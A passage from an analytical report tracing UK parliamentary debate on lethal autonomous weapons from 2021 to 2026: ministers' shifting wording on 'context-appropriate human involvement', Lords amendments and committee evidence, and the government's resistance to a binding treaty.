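Members received commentary on international developments, briefings on British policy and invitations to events. Parliamentary staff could join too. Membership did not "presume support for any specific policy recommendations", so it indicates concern about autonomy in weapons but not necessarily support for a treaty. The rule presumably made it easier for a Conservative peer or a bishop to join. Even so, the list included no Conservative MPs, although the party had a large majority in the Commons at the time. Smith, Browne and Clement-Jones had raised the subject in Parliament before the network existed, so their membership does not show that the campaign persuaded them.

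### "Context-appropriate human involvement"

On 1 November 2021, Clement-Jones asked the government in an oral question what it thought of calls in Geneva that August for a legally binding instrument. Baroness Goldie, a defence minister, said that Britain and its partners were "unconvinced", because humanitarian law already provided a robust framework. Four peers then tried to get a commitment on human control (transcript, Parallel Parliament, 2021).

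Lord West wanted a human somewhere in every chain of decisions that ends in a death. Goldie replied that all weapons had to comply with humanitarian law. Lord Lancaster of Kimbolton, a Conservative and former defence minister, asked her to confirm that Britain had agreed not to develop autonomous weapons. The standard assurance would have answered this friendly question, but she said instead that British forces "do not use systems that employ lethal force without context-appropriate human involvement". Lord Coaker, for Labour, asked her to say "unequivocally" that there would always be human oversight. She answered that it was impossible to transfer accountability to a machine. When Baroness Smith of Newnham, a Liberal Democrat, asked again, Goldie repeated her answer to Lancaster.

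In her sentence, "do not use" describes the present, whereas the earlier assurances covered development and the 2013 promise had said "always". "Involvement" is weaker than "control", since a person can be involved in an attack without being able to stop it. "Context-appropriate" lets the government decide how much involvement a situation needs. But her sentence applies to any system that uses lethal force, while the old assurance covered only "fully autonomous" weapons.

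In *Government refuses to rule out development of lethal autonomous weapons*, UNA-UK called the new wording less reassuring than the standard assurance and pointed out that the government might consider it appropriate, in some contexts, to use lethal force without a human in the loop. Computer Weekly's *Minister refuses to rule out fully autonomous lethal weapons* took a similar line. Goldie had avoided a direct question, and UNA-UK was right about what the phrase allowed, though it was more generous to the older assurance than the Lords committee had been in 2018.

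A week later, during the committee stage of the Armed Forces Bill, Baroness Smith asked what the phrase meant. Speaking from memory, Goldie replied that she had told the House that Britain opposed the "creation and use" of systems without such involvement (Parallel Parliament, *Armed Forces Bill Debate*). This was stronger than her words on 1 November because it covered development. She then said that a person had to have "some form of control" over the weapon's effect in a way that satisfied humanitarian law. This could mean control in real time or "setting clear operational parameters for a system".

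Burt had given much the same answer in 2013. Goldie at least tied hers to the law, so the parameters had to be tight enough to keep an attack lawful, but she did not say how tight that was.

### Lord Browne's amendment to the Armed Forces Bill

Goldie was responding that day to a new version of Browne's amendment. Browne had asked whether the soldier, the commander, the manufacturer or the programmer would stand trial if an autonomous weapon committed a war crime. Goldie agreed that such questions were vital and admitted that the ministry did not yet have all the answers. But she argued that the law applies to the action, whatever the tool, so personnel already had the same protection as with conventional weapons. She also said that a review would quickly go out of date and would take staff away from the work it was meant to examine. Browne conceded that any report would date quickly and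 withdrew the amendment. He still wanted a way for ministers to report to Parliament, so that a 24-year-old using these weapons could be confident of acting within the law.

He returned to the issue at report stage on 23 November. UK Parliament's *Armed Forces Bill* (2021) lists Browne, Clement-Jones and Lord Craig of Radley, another former Chief of the Defence Staff, as supporters of Amendment 29. The amendment would have required the Defence Secretary to commission a review within three months of the bill becoming law, and to report to Parliament within a year after that. The review would have considered which technologies might emerge, how domestic and international law should change, and what protection and guidance personnel would need. Under a new paragraph, it would also have covered Britain's engagement with "current and new routes" to a legally binding instrument. That paragraph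 matched the campaign's position, but no source shows that the campaign drafted it.

Its influence on the debate is easier to establish. Baroness Bennett of Manor Castle, a Green peer who was not on the network's published list, told the House that when the government wrote to UNA-UK in February, it said British weapons "will always be under human control". She found it "very concerning" that the language seemed to have "gone backwards", as other speakers had suggested. She also used research by Drone Wars UK to ask about Protector, a new armed drone described as "autonomy enabled" (Parallel Parliament). UNA-UK later listed the debate among those in which members had used campaign analysis against the new position.

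Other supporters gave their own reasons. Houghton said that the ministry spent most of its time on immediate crises and that the amendment would help it "get ahead of the game". Craig worried about soldiers who risk their lives and then face years of legal proceedings. Clement-Jones cited Goldie's remark of 1 November that it was more important to understand which characteristics make a system lawful than to define it, and called this "a direct invitation to pass this amendment". His speech is reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *All 1 Lord Clement-Jones contributions to the Armed Forces Act 2021* (2021).

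Goldie again resisted. In his closing speech Browne rejected the argument that a review would slow the ministry's work, saying it would only bring together what the government ought to be doing anyway. He was glad that officials checked whether new weapons complied with the law, but asked why Britain did not publish the results when the United States and others did. He said he did not mind the three months if ministers promised to do the work transparently. He then withdrew the amendment without a vote.

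### Whether policy had changed

In January 2022 the Ministry of Defence was asked the campaign's question directly, in written question HL5479: whether the government still maintained that Britain had no fully autonomous weapons and no intention of developing them. Goldie answered on 27 January that the government's position was "clear and unchanged", and repeated the old assurance almost word for word. In the text on Parallel Parliament, she also promised that in deploying "autonomous weapon systems" the government would always ensure "meaningful and context-appropriate human involvement across the system lifecycle". Quin had given the Commons nearly the same answer the day before.

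The government's opposition to a treaty had not changed either. In November James Cleverly, a Foreign Office minister, had been "unconvinced of the utility of a global ban" (Parallel Parliament), and Goldie rejected a legally binding instrument in another of her answers on 27 January. Four days later, during a statement on sanctions against Russia by the Foreign Secretary, Liz Truss, the independent MP Jonathan Edwards quoted Vladimir Putin's remark that whoever leads in artificial intelligence will rule the world (Parallel Parliament, *Russia*, 2022). He asked Truss why the government seemed reluctant to support binding controls.

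So "clear and unchanged" was accurate about both the assurance on fully autonomous weapons and the least demanding form of human control, because the government had accepted since 2013 that setting parameters was enough. The looseness that UNA-UK found in the new phrase had existed for eight years, but the word "always" had obscured it.

But the January answers did not restore what the government had told UNA-UK the previous February. Involvement "across the system lifecycle" can include an engineer who tests the software years before an attack and has no control over the attack itself. The answers also did not match Lord Astor's account of 2014, because if parameters are enough, nobody has to assess each target. There is no evidence that British forces had stopped assessing each target, but ministers were now describing a standard that would allow them to stop.

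The January answers also referred to deploying autonomous weapons, which Lord Astor had said in 2013 did not exist and might never exist. Ministers now distinguished "fully autonomous" weapons, which Britain would not develop, from "autonomous" ones, which it might deploy. Only Quin hinted at the difference, describing fully autonomous weapons as operating without human intervention in the chain of command. On balance, the wording changed more than the policy. Britain had not permitted itself to build anything that Burt's test would have excluded, but it had stopped promising human control in terms that campaigners could hold it to. The phrase Goldie used in November became the limit in the defence AI policy of June 2022. *New UK Government position on "autonomous weapons"* (Moyes, 2022) welcomed the policy for recognising that there was a limit but criticised its lack of detail.

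## Written questions, the Lords inquiry and the dispute over a treaty since 2022

On 15 June 2022 the Ministry of Defence published *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* alongside its Defence AI Strategy, giving campaigners a written policy to ask about. In the paper, the ministry said that weapons that identify, select and attack targets without context-appropriate human involvement were not acceptable. It also abandoned its old, narrow definition of autonomy. Moyes, writing for members of the UK campaign, welcomed this change because the old definition had directed concern at machines that might never exist. He also welcomed the ministry's acceptance that ethics as well as law should decide where the limit lies.

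But the ministry did not explain how anyone should judge whether human involvement was appropriate. Moyes pointed out that it had set no limits on how long or over what area a weapon may operate. It also did not require users to understand a weapon's target profile, the pattern of sensor data that makes it fire, and it took no position on machines that fire at people. He thought the military was in effect telling the public to "leave it to us".

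### The nine questions

Some members of the campaign's parliamentary network then met the minister and officials, and nine written questions followed in August and September 2022. According to UNA-UK's *Summary of recent UK parliamentary engagement on autonomous weapons*, the Bishop of Oxford asked three of them and Lord Clement-Jones at least five. UNA-UK does not say who drafted the questions, though they closely match the gaps Moyes had listed.

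In HL2031 the bishop asked what assessment the government had made of the "specific ethical problems" of autonomous weapons that target humans. The ministry repeated its general policy and said it was aware of ethical concerns about misuse, but did not mention any assessment. Its reply also did not address the campaign's objection, which applies even when the weapons work as intended and their users obey the law. UNA-UK suggested a narrower follow-up question about whether ministers would accept a system that picks out people by biometrics, or by their perceived gender, race or age.

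In HL2032, the bishop asked for an assurance that a person would supervise the weapon at the point of any decision to take a human life. The ministry did not give one, but said that people could also exercise control by setting a system's operational parameters, as ministers had argued since 2013. It gave missile defences as an example. The campaign accepts that limits on time, area and type of target can be part of human control, so UNA-UK did not dispute the principle, but it wanted to know where the limits were. Missile defences were also a poor example, because they are built to shoot at missiles and the bishop had asked about people.

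In HL2086, Clement-Jones asked how the ministry would turn "context appropriate human involvement" into guidance that officers could use. Baroness Goldie answered on 20 September that officials were "currently exploring processes" for this, according to the text on Parallel Parliament. She added that the legal review of each new weapon feeds into the instructions for using it. So three months after publishing the policy, the ministry was still working out what its central phrase meant in practice, and any answer in the legal reviews was not public.

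The campaign counted more than 20 parliamentary questions, 10 oral interventions and three events over about two years, and credited the network with the increase. These are the campaign's own figures, and they do not measure influence. The activity included a hearing of the all-party group on artificial intelligence on 7 September 2022, which Clement-Jones co-chaired. The group's *Artificial Intelligence, National Security & Defence* (2023) lists two witnesses from the campaign's member organisations, Verity Coyle of Amnesty International and Taniel Yusef, who coordinated the UK campaign's work with technology developers.

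### Three reasons against a treaty

In HL2033, his most carefully constructed question, the bishop asked whether Britain would support a treaty that prohibited weapons without context-appropriate human involvement and regulated the rest. The prohibition would therefore have covered only weapons the ministry had just called unacceptable. The ministry still refused and gave three reasons, which Parallel Parliament reproduces.

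Its first reason was the familiar argument that existing humanitarian law is enough. UNA-UK replied that almost a decade of international debate had shown the need for additional rules, and that the ministry itself said it wanted "clear international norms". Norms need not be binding, however, which weakens the second point. Britain had instead proposed that states in the CCW draw up a compendium of best practices.

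The ministry also argued that, since states had not agreed on definitions, a treaty "would have to ban undefined systems". UNA-UK called this a mischaracterisation, because the purpose of negotiations would be to agree on what to ban. Yusef later made the same point to a Lords committee, saying that treaty negotiations almost never begin with definitions. The bishop's wording raises another problem for the ministry, because if "context-appropriate human involvement" is too vague for a treaty, it is hard to see how it can firmly limit British weapons. The ministry could reply that it can interpret its own policy as it goes along, whereas other governments would have a say in interpreting a treaty. That is a coherent reason to avoid a treaty, but it also confirms how much discretion the policy leaves.

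Finally, the ministry said that a ban on undefined systems could severely affect legitimate research. UNA-UK contrasted this with the government's plan to legislate for autonomous ships so that regulation would not slow innovation. The comparison is not strong, because a law that allows new ships is quite different from a treaty that restricts weapons. Laura Nolan, a software engineer who left Google over its work on the US military's Project Maven, had a better reply. She told the Lords committee that many arms manufacturers wanted clearer rules because they did not know what they could responsibly or legally build.

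### Campaigners before the Lords committee

The House of Lords set up that committee, on AI in weapon systems, in January 2023 at Clement-Jones's suggestion. The campaign had publicly hoped for such an inquiry. Lord Lisvane, a former Clerk of the House of Commons, chaired it, and three members of the campaign's network sat on it: Clement-Jones, Lord Browne and Baroness Hodgson. The committee heard 35 witnesses and received nearly 70 written submissions, according to Drone Wars UK's *Proceed with caution*. Drone Wars UK had sent one of the submissions.

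Richard Moyes, by then coordinator of the international campaign, appeared before the AI in Weapons Systems Committee on 8 June with Noel Sharkey. Lord Grocott, a Labour peer, asked them to name an existing weapon they wanted banned. In the committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023) for that day, Moyes said he was not sure that any current system was straightforwardly impossible to control. He placed loitering munitions such as the Israeli HAROP, which can circle an area looking for targets, "on the boundaries" of what was acceptable. His clearest example was the sentry guns on the Korean border, which could fire at people autonomously but were not being used that way.

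This answer made the campaign's case harder to picture. Moyes argued that armies had long been able to build such guns but had mostly chosen not to use them autonomously, so a ban would be easier now than after they relied on them. Lord Hamilton of Epsom, a Conservative and former defence minister, asked whether Moyes would still want the ban if North Korea had an identical system. Moyes said he would. He conceded that the guns would be militarily useful, but said the same was true of anti-personnel landmines, which many states had given up.

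Sharkey used MANTIS, a German gun that shoots down incoming mortar shells, as an example of how an acceptable system could become an unacceptable one. He said its maker's literature showed that it could also locate where a shell came from. If it then fired back automatically, it might hit a village, because it would not check for civilians around the mortar. Ministers argued that Britain needed no prohibition because it would not develop autonomous weapons itself. Sharkey called this "extremely blinkered", since other countries might develop them.

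Moyes made his most important concession when the Bishop of Coventry asked whether existing law merely needed interpretation. Moyes wanted commanders to have a duty to understand what would trigger a weapon and to limit how long and where it operates, but he accepted that these rules could be seen as spelling out what the law already implied. Only the ban on targeting people would clearly go beyond it. On the rules for use, then, he and the government disagreed less about the content of the law than about whether to write it into a treaty, and he said he did not feel "a million miles away" from British officials. He had little faith in national weapons reviews as a substitute, because lawyers can test a weapon only against existing rules and secret reviews do not set a standard for other countries.

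Nolan and Yusef gave evidence three weeks later, on 29 June. Hamilton asked whether the campaign was like the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament and wanted Britain to give up all its autonomous weapons. Both said no (AI in Weapons Systems Committee, *Corrected oral evidence*, 2023). Nolan said nobody was asking Britain to scrap its missile defences, and that the main question was whether machines should be able to target humans. Hamilton replied that he had thought the campaign's name "meant what it said on the tin".

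Browne wanted technical evidence on whether software could weigh civilian harm against military advantage. Nolan said it could not, because a weapon might classify the objects in front of it, but the value of destroying a target depends on the wider campaign, which only the commander knows. She also doubted that human supervision would solve the problem, since people are bad at monitoring a machine that is usually right.

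On policy, Yusef objected that "context-appropriate" did not specify which contexts mattered, who decided or how anyone could check. Christian Enemark, an academic who appeared alongside her, was more hopeful and thought the phrase could be useful once someone had defined it. Lord Houghton complained that the witnesses wanted to add complexity when the committee wanted to make progress. He asked them to agree that Britain should "proceed with caution", provided that it fielded only weapons whose behaviour people could understand and predict, and that people kept meaningful control. Yusef agreed about caution but said that it required a binding treaty.

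### The resolution of 2023

When the committee asked Moyes for a single recommendation to the government, he said Britain should join a resolution on autonomous weapons at the UN General Assembly that autumn. In September, Article 36's *Lords Inquiry on AI in weapons systems* called on Britain to co-sponsor the resolution as well as vote for it, and to stop treating the CCW as the only forum.

The Assembly adopted the resolution in December. Clement-Jones later told the Lords that Britain had supported it. That support committed the government to little, because the resolution asked the Secretary-General to collect states' views and did not start negotiations. The United Kingdom's *Input to UN Secretary-General’s Report on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)* then argued that the CCW was the right forum and that its consensus rule was "crucial". Britain reasoned that any rules had to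 apply to all countries likely to develop the weapons, so all of those countries had to negotiate them.

The same submission contains a definition of "fully autonomous" weapons, which campaigners had sought for years. It describes them as weapons that either lack "context appropriate human involvement" or operate beyond human responsibility and accountability. Ministers' familiar assurance that Britain has no intention of developing such weapons is therefore almost circular, since it means that Britain will not develop weapons with less human involvement than it considers appropriate.

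Elsewhere the United Kingdom was more specific than in 2022. It listed time, environment and the risks of a system's behaviour among the factors that determine the human role, and said that personnel must understand a weapon's expected effect. It also denied that involvement across the "lifecycle" would shift accountability from commanders to developers, a point the earlier wording had left unclear. It still set no minimum level of control and did not discuss weapons that target people.

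### "Proceed with Caution" and the government's reply

The committee published its report, *Proceed with Caution*, at the end of 2023. When the House debated it on 19 April 2024, Lisvane set out four priorities (Parallel Parliament (2024)). He said Britain should lead international efforts to regulate the weapons, adopt a working definition of them, ensure human control at every stage of a system's life and reform how the ministry buys software. The committee also wanted Britain to lead efforts to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons.

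On the first priority, the committee called for an "effective international instrument" but left open whether it should be a treaty or non-binding guidance. It shared the campaign's sense of urgency but did not adopt the campaign's main demand. Drone Wars UK thought that a panel drawn from "the core of the UK's political and military establishment" was never likely to oppose new weapons, and saw much of the report as a guide to introducing them. But it welcomed the committee's scepticism about the weapons' claimed benefits and its emphasis on human control.

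The government had replied in February. It accepted that people must keep meaningful control and remain accountable, and agreed to be more open about its ethics panel. It refused to adopt a definition or to support an international instrument. It also accepted the importance of accountability to Parliament, but Lisvane said it made no apparent effort to show how this would work. He gave the reply "two cheers". Lord Mitchell, another committee member, called it "tepid and, on occasion, wrong".

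The Earl of Minto, the defence minister who answered the debate, said a swift agreement on an instrument would be "a gift to our adversaries". He argued that states which ignored the law could use a definition to constrain the capabilities and research of states that obeyed it. This is a real danger if hostile governments help write the text. But Britain need not join a treaty it dislikes, and in the CCW it can block one. Minto's argument is therefore a better case for keeping the talks in the CCW than for opposing any treaty.

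Earl Attlee, a Conservative, argued that a treaty would be hard to negotiate. In Ukraine both sides jam the radio links to each other's drones, and a drone that can choose its own target keeps working when the link fails. He said an army fighting for survival would have to use that capability "absent any relevant treaty". A campaigner could use the same example to argue for a treaty, though a country losing a war probably would not comply with it.

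Minto also said that the ministry "will always have context-appropriate human involvement and, therefore, meaningful human control". This restored the word "always" from 2013, but applied it to the flexible standard of "context-appropriate" involvement. He also treated such involvement as a guarantee of meaningful control, which the campaign disputed.

The evidence sessions had not persuaded every member. Hamilton said he did not understand why the committee had heard from so many people from Stop Killer Robots, and cited their acceptance of the Phalanx gun. The campaign had answered his objection in 2023 by taking a moderate position on missile defence, but had not convinced him that its remaining demands were worthwhile.

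### Labour in government

At Labour's 2021 conference John Healey, then shadow defence secretary, promised that the party would "lead moves in the UN to negotiate new multilateral arms controls" for space, cyber and AI. Minor (2024) reminded ministers of this promise in July 2024, when Healey had just become Defence Secretary, in *Why the new UK government should support a treaty on autonomous weapons*, a paper for Article 36. She asked the new government to stop speaking against a treaty, build partnerships with supportive countries and back negotiations in the General Assembly. She wrote that nearly 120 countries wanted a treaty, including NATO members such as Germany and the Netherlands. Support from NATO members makes it harder to argue that a treaty would necessarily threaten Western defence.

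Healey had not specifically mentioned autonomous weapons in his promise. Baroness Anderson of Stoke-on-Trent, speaking for Labour in the April debate, had asked for a definition agreed with allies and insisted on human accountability, but had not called for a treaty. Ministers were therefore less bound to meet campaigners' demands than the 2021 quotation suggests.

The first direct test came that October, when the government was asked in a written question whether it supported a treaty. The minister answering was Lord Coaker, who in opposition had pressed Goldie for an unequivocal promise of human oversight. According to Parallel Parliament, he replied that Britain was committed to the CCW's 2023 mandate, under which states were to formulate elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature". The instrument could be a treaty or something weaker, and Coaker did not say whether the government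 supported a treaty. He also did not repeat the claim that a treaty would help adversaries, so on this occasion the government did at least what Minor had asked for first.

UNA-UK was encouraged by remarks that the Prime Minister, Keir Starmer, made at the General Assembly, in which it saw "early signs" of a shift. Melanie Ward MP chaired a roundtable on 4 February 2025, which the Parliamentary Human Rights Group's *Panel Event in support of UN Treaty on Autonomous Weapons Systems* also records. Minor spoke there, as did Alexander Kmentt, the Austrian diplomat responsible for disarmament, and Alexi Drew of the International Committee of the Red Cross. Drew said that the law had no gap, but that differing interpretations of it had led to permissive uses of the weapons. Moyes had told the Lords something similar. On this view, the government can be right that the law applies, and clearer rules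 can still be needed. Kmentt warned that waiting for Russia and China to agree would give the weapons time to spread, including to terrorist groups.

On 30 June 2025 the Labour MP Markus Campbell-Savours asked in the Commons whether regulation of autonomous weapons was adequate (Westminster Brief, *Autonomous Weapons Systems*, 2025). Luke Pollard, the armed forces minister, said that compliance with humanitarian law was "absolutely essential". Campbell-Savours then quoted the warning in the government's Strategic Defence Review that competitors were unlikely to follow common ethical standards, and asked what specific measures ministers were taking to limit the harm. In the exchange Westminster Brief reproduces, Pollard referred to dialogue "through the UN and other processes" but named no measure.

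Campbell-Savours also chaired a roundtable that the campaign co-hosted with the all-party group on human rights, though there is no evidence that the campaign prompted his question. At the roundtable Andy Bailey, for the UK campaign, described systems that reportedly use personal data to score people as potential targets. UNA-UK reported that all the panellists thought an operator with only seconds to approve a target did not have meaningful control. On that view, a standard that merely requires a person to be involved is too weak, because such an operator is involved in every attack.

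In November 2025 another written question asked whether the Foreign Office would support treaty negotiations in 2027. Stephen Doughty again gave no direct answer. In the text on Parallel Parliament, he defended the CCW as "inclusive, expert and consensus based" and said that its conclusions would therefore have the most meaningful impact. A rule that Russia and the United States both accepted would be worth more than one that neither did, but his argument depends on the CCW reaching a conclusion. Yusef had given the campaign's answer in 2023, when Hamilton asked whether a treaty without Russia was viable. She said that laws set a standard even for those who break them, and that nobody can accuse a state of breaking a law that does not exist.

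### Parliament in 2026

Baroness Helic, a Conservative peer, raised the treaty question with ministers again on 5 June 2026, in a Lords debate on AI and society that the Archbishop of Canterbury had secured. *Autonomous weapons an Oppenheimer moment peer warns* (Langford, 2026) reports her argument that autonomous weapons might matter as much as nuclear arms while being far cheaper and easier to spread. Helic asked whether the government was committed to meaningful human control over lethal force, and whether it supported efforts to regulate or prohibit fully autonomous weapons.

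A new Armed Forces Bill gave peers another chance to propose an amendment like Browne's of 2021. The government introduced the bill in January, and the two Houses were still exchanging amendments on 1 December, according to UK Parliament. In UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Committee of the Whole House* (2026), which runs to 26 August, the amendments to the bill's first 36 clauses dealt with subjects such as housing, stalking and military courts, and none concerned autonomous weapons.

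The CCW's November 2026 pledge to develop rules fits Doughty's argument better than the campaign's, since it came from the forum he had defended. Coaker and Doughty had left open whether Britain wants such rules to be legally binding, and the pledge makes that question more urgent for MPs and peers.
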